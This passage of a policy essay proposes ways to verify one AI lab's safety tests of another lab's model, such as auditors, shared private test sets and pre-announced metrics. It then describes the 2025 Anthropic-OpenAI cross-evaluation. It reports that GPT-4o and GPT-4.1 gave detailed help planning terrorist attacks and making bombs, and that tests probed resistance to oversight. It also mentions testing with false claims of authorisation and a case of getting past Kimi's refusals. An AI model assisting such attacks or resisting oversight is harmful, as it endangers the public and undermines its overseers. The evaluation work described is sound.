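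Outside auditors would probably help most in checking Anthropic's GLM-5.3 results. An auditor who signed a confidentiality agreement could inspect the internal benchmark, run Mythos Preview on ExploitBench and count the research sessions that produced nothing. The nearest public precedent is the outside review of OpenAI's gpt-oss study. Those reviewers had little time and OpenAI set the scope, so an auditor of a test on a rival's model would need more freedom. It would also help if the auditor could publish a statement without the lab's approval, except for details that would help an attacker.

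A shared private test set works best when an organization with no model of its own keeps the questions and sends each lab only the scores. SecureBio's biology exams come fairly close to this arrangement. For cyber, a group could collect unpublished software flaws, test every new model on them and publish them once the software's owners had fixed them. The group would have to guard the collection very carefully, because it would be valuable to attackers.

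Choosing metrics in advance takes almost no effort. Anthropic could announce that it will run every open-weight model above a certain size on three named benchmarks within six weeks of release. It could commit to counting complete exploits, comparing each model with the same two Claude models and publishing every score. It could still add unplanned findings, such as a browser exploit, if it labelled them as unplanned. Announcing the plan would also deal with most selective publication, because outsiders would notice a missing result.

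A right of reply would have been useful for Anthropic's test with false claims of authorisation, since Z.ai could have explained which of GLM-5.3's responses it intended. A week's notice would probably be enough, as long as the developer couldn't veto publication. The lab should send details of unfixed flaws to the software's maintainers, not to a competitor. A developer may ignore the offer, as Mindgard says Moonshot did when Mindgard reported getting past Kimi's refusals.

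### The 2025 tests between OpenAI and Anthropic

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models by agreement. OpenAI (2025) called the exercise the first of its kind, and both companies published their results on 27 August. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models.

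Anthropic ran its internal tests on OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 for comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI each relaxed some external filters that would have interfered with the other's tests. An agent built on a version of Claude Opus 4 invented thousands of situations and conversed with each model, and another copy of Opus 4 scored the conversations. The conversations didn't show the scorer which model it was judging, except in rare cases where the model named itself. The misuse scores came from about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns.

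Bowman and colleagues judged o3 to be as well aligned as Anthropic's own models or better. They were more critical of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which gave detailed help with requests such as planning terrorist attacks or making improvised bombs, often without being given a pretext. Claude Opus 4 did many of the same things but resisted more. A lab with a commercial interest can therefore publish results that favour a rival, at least when the rival is testing its models at the same time.

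Even with consent, Anthropic couldn't get its tools to work with o3-pro or run tests that needed the models' private reasoning. It also had more access to its own models and more experience with them, so Bowman and colleagues didn't prioritise precise numerical comparisons. They also warn that the absolute scores aren't meaningful, because the scores depend heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts.

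Before publishing, the companies exchanged results to reduce the chance of serious misunderstandings. OpenAI also noted in its report that it had since launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially better in areas such as sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Readers could therefore learn from the developer that some results of the June tests might be out of date by August.

Outsiders still couldn't check everything. The two labs had agreed to partly relax their filters for each other, but customers could use the tested models and the two Claude models only with the filters fully in place. Anthropic was releasing some of its test materials, but the agent that ran the conversations used a version of Claude trained to help with anything, which ordinary customers couldn't get.

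The exercise also tested what models are inclined to do, such as cooperate with misuse or resist oversight, rather than whether they can build exploits or help make a weapon. Its procedures would work for dangerous-capability tests too, but its scores don't measure how dangerous a model is.

An agreement between Anthropic and Z.ai would be harder to reach. Anthropic doesn't need permission to test GLM-5.3, so Z.ai would have little to offer. But Z.ai could tell Anthropic which settings work best, when the model's training data ends and which of its refusals are deliberate. In return, Anthropic could let Z.ai test Claude under the same conditions. Anthropic might well refuse to switch off Claude's safeguards for a Chinese competitor, in which case a government institute could run those tests for both companies.
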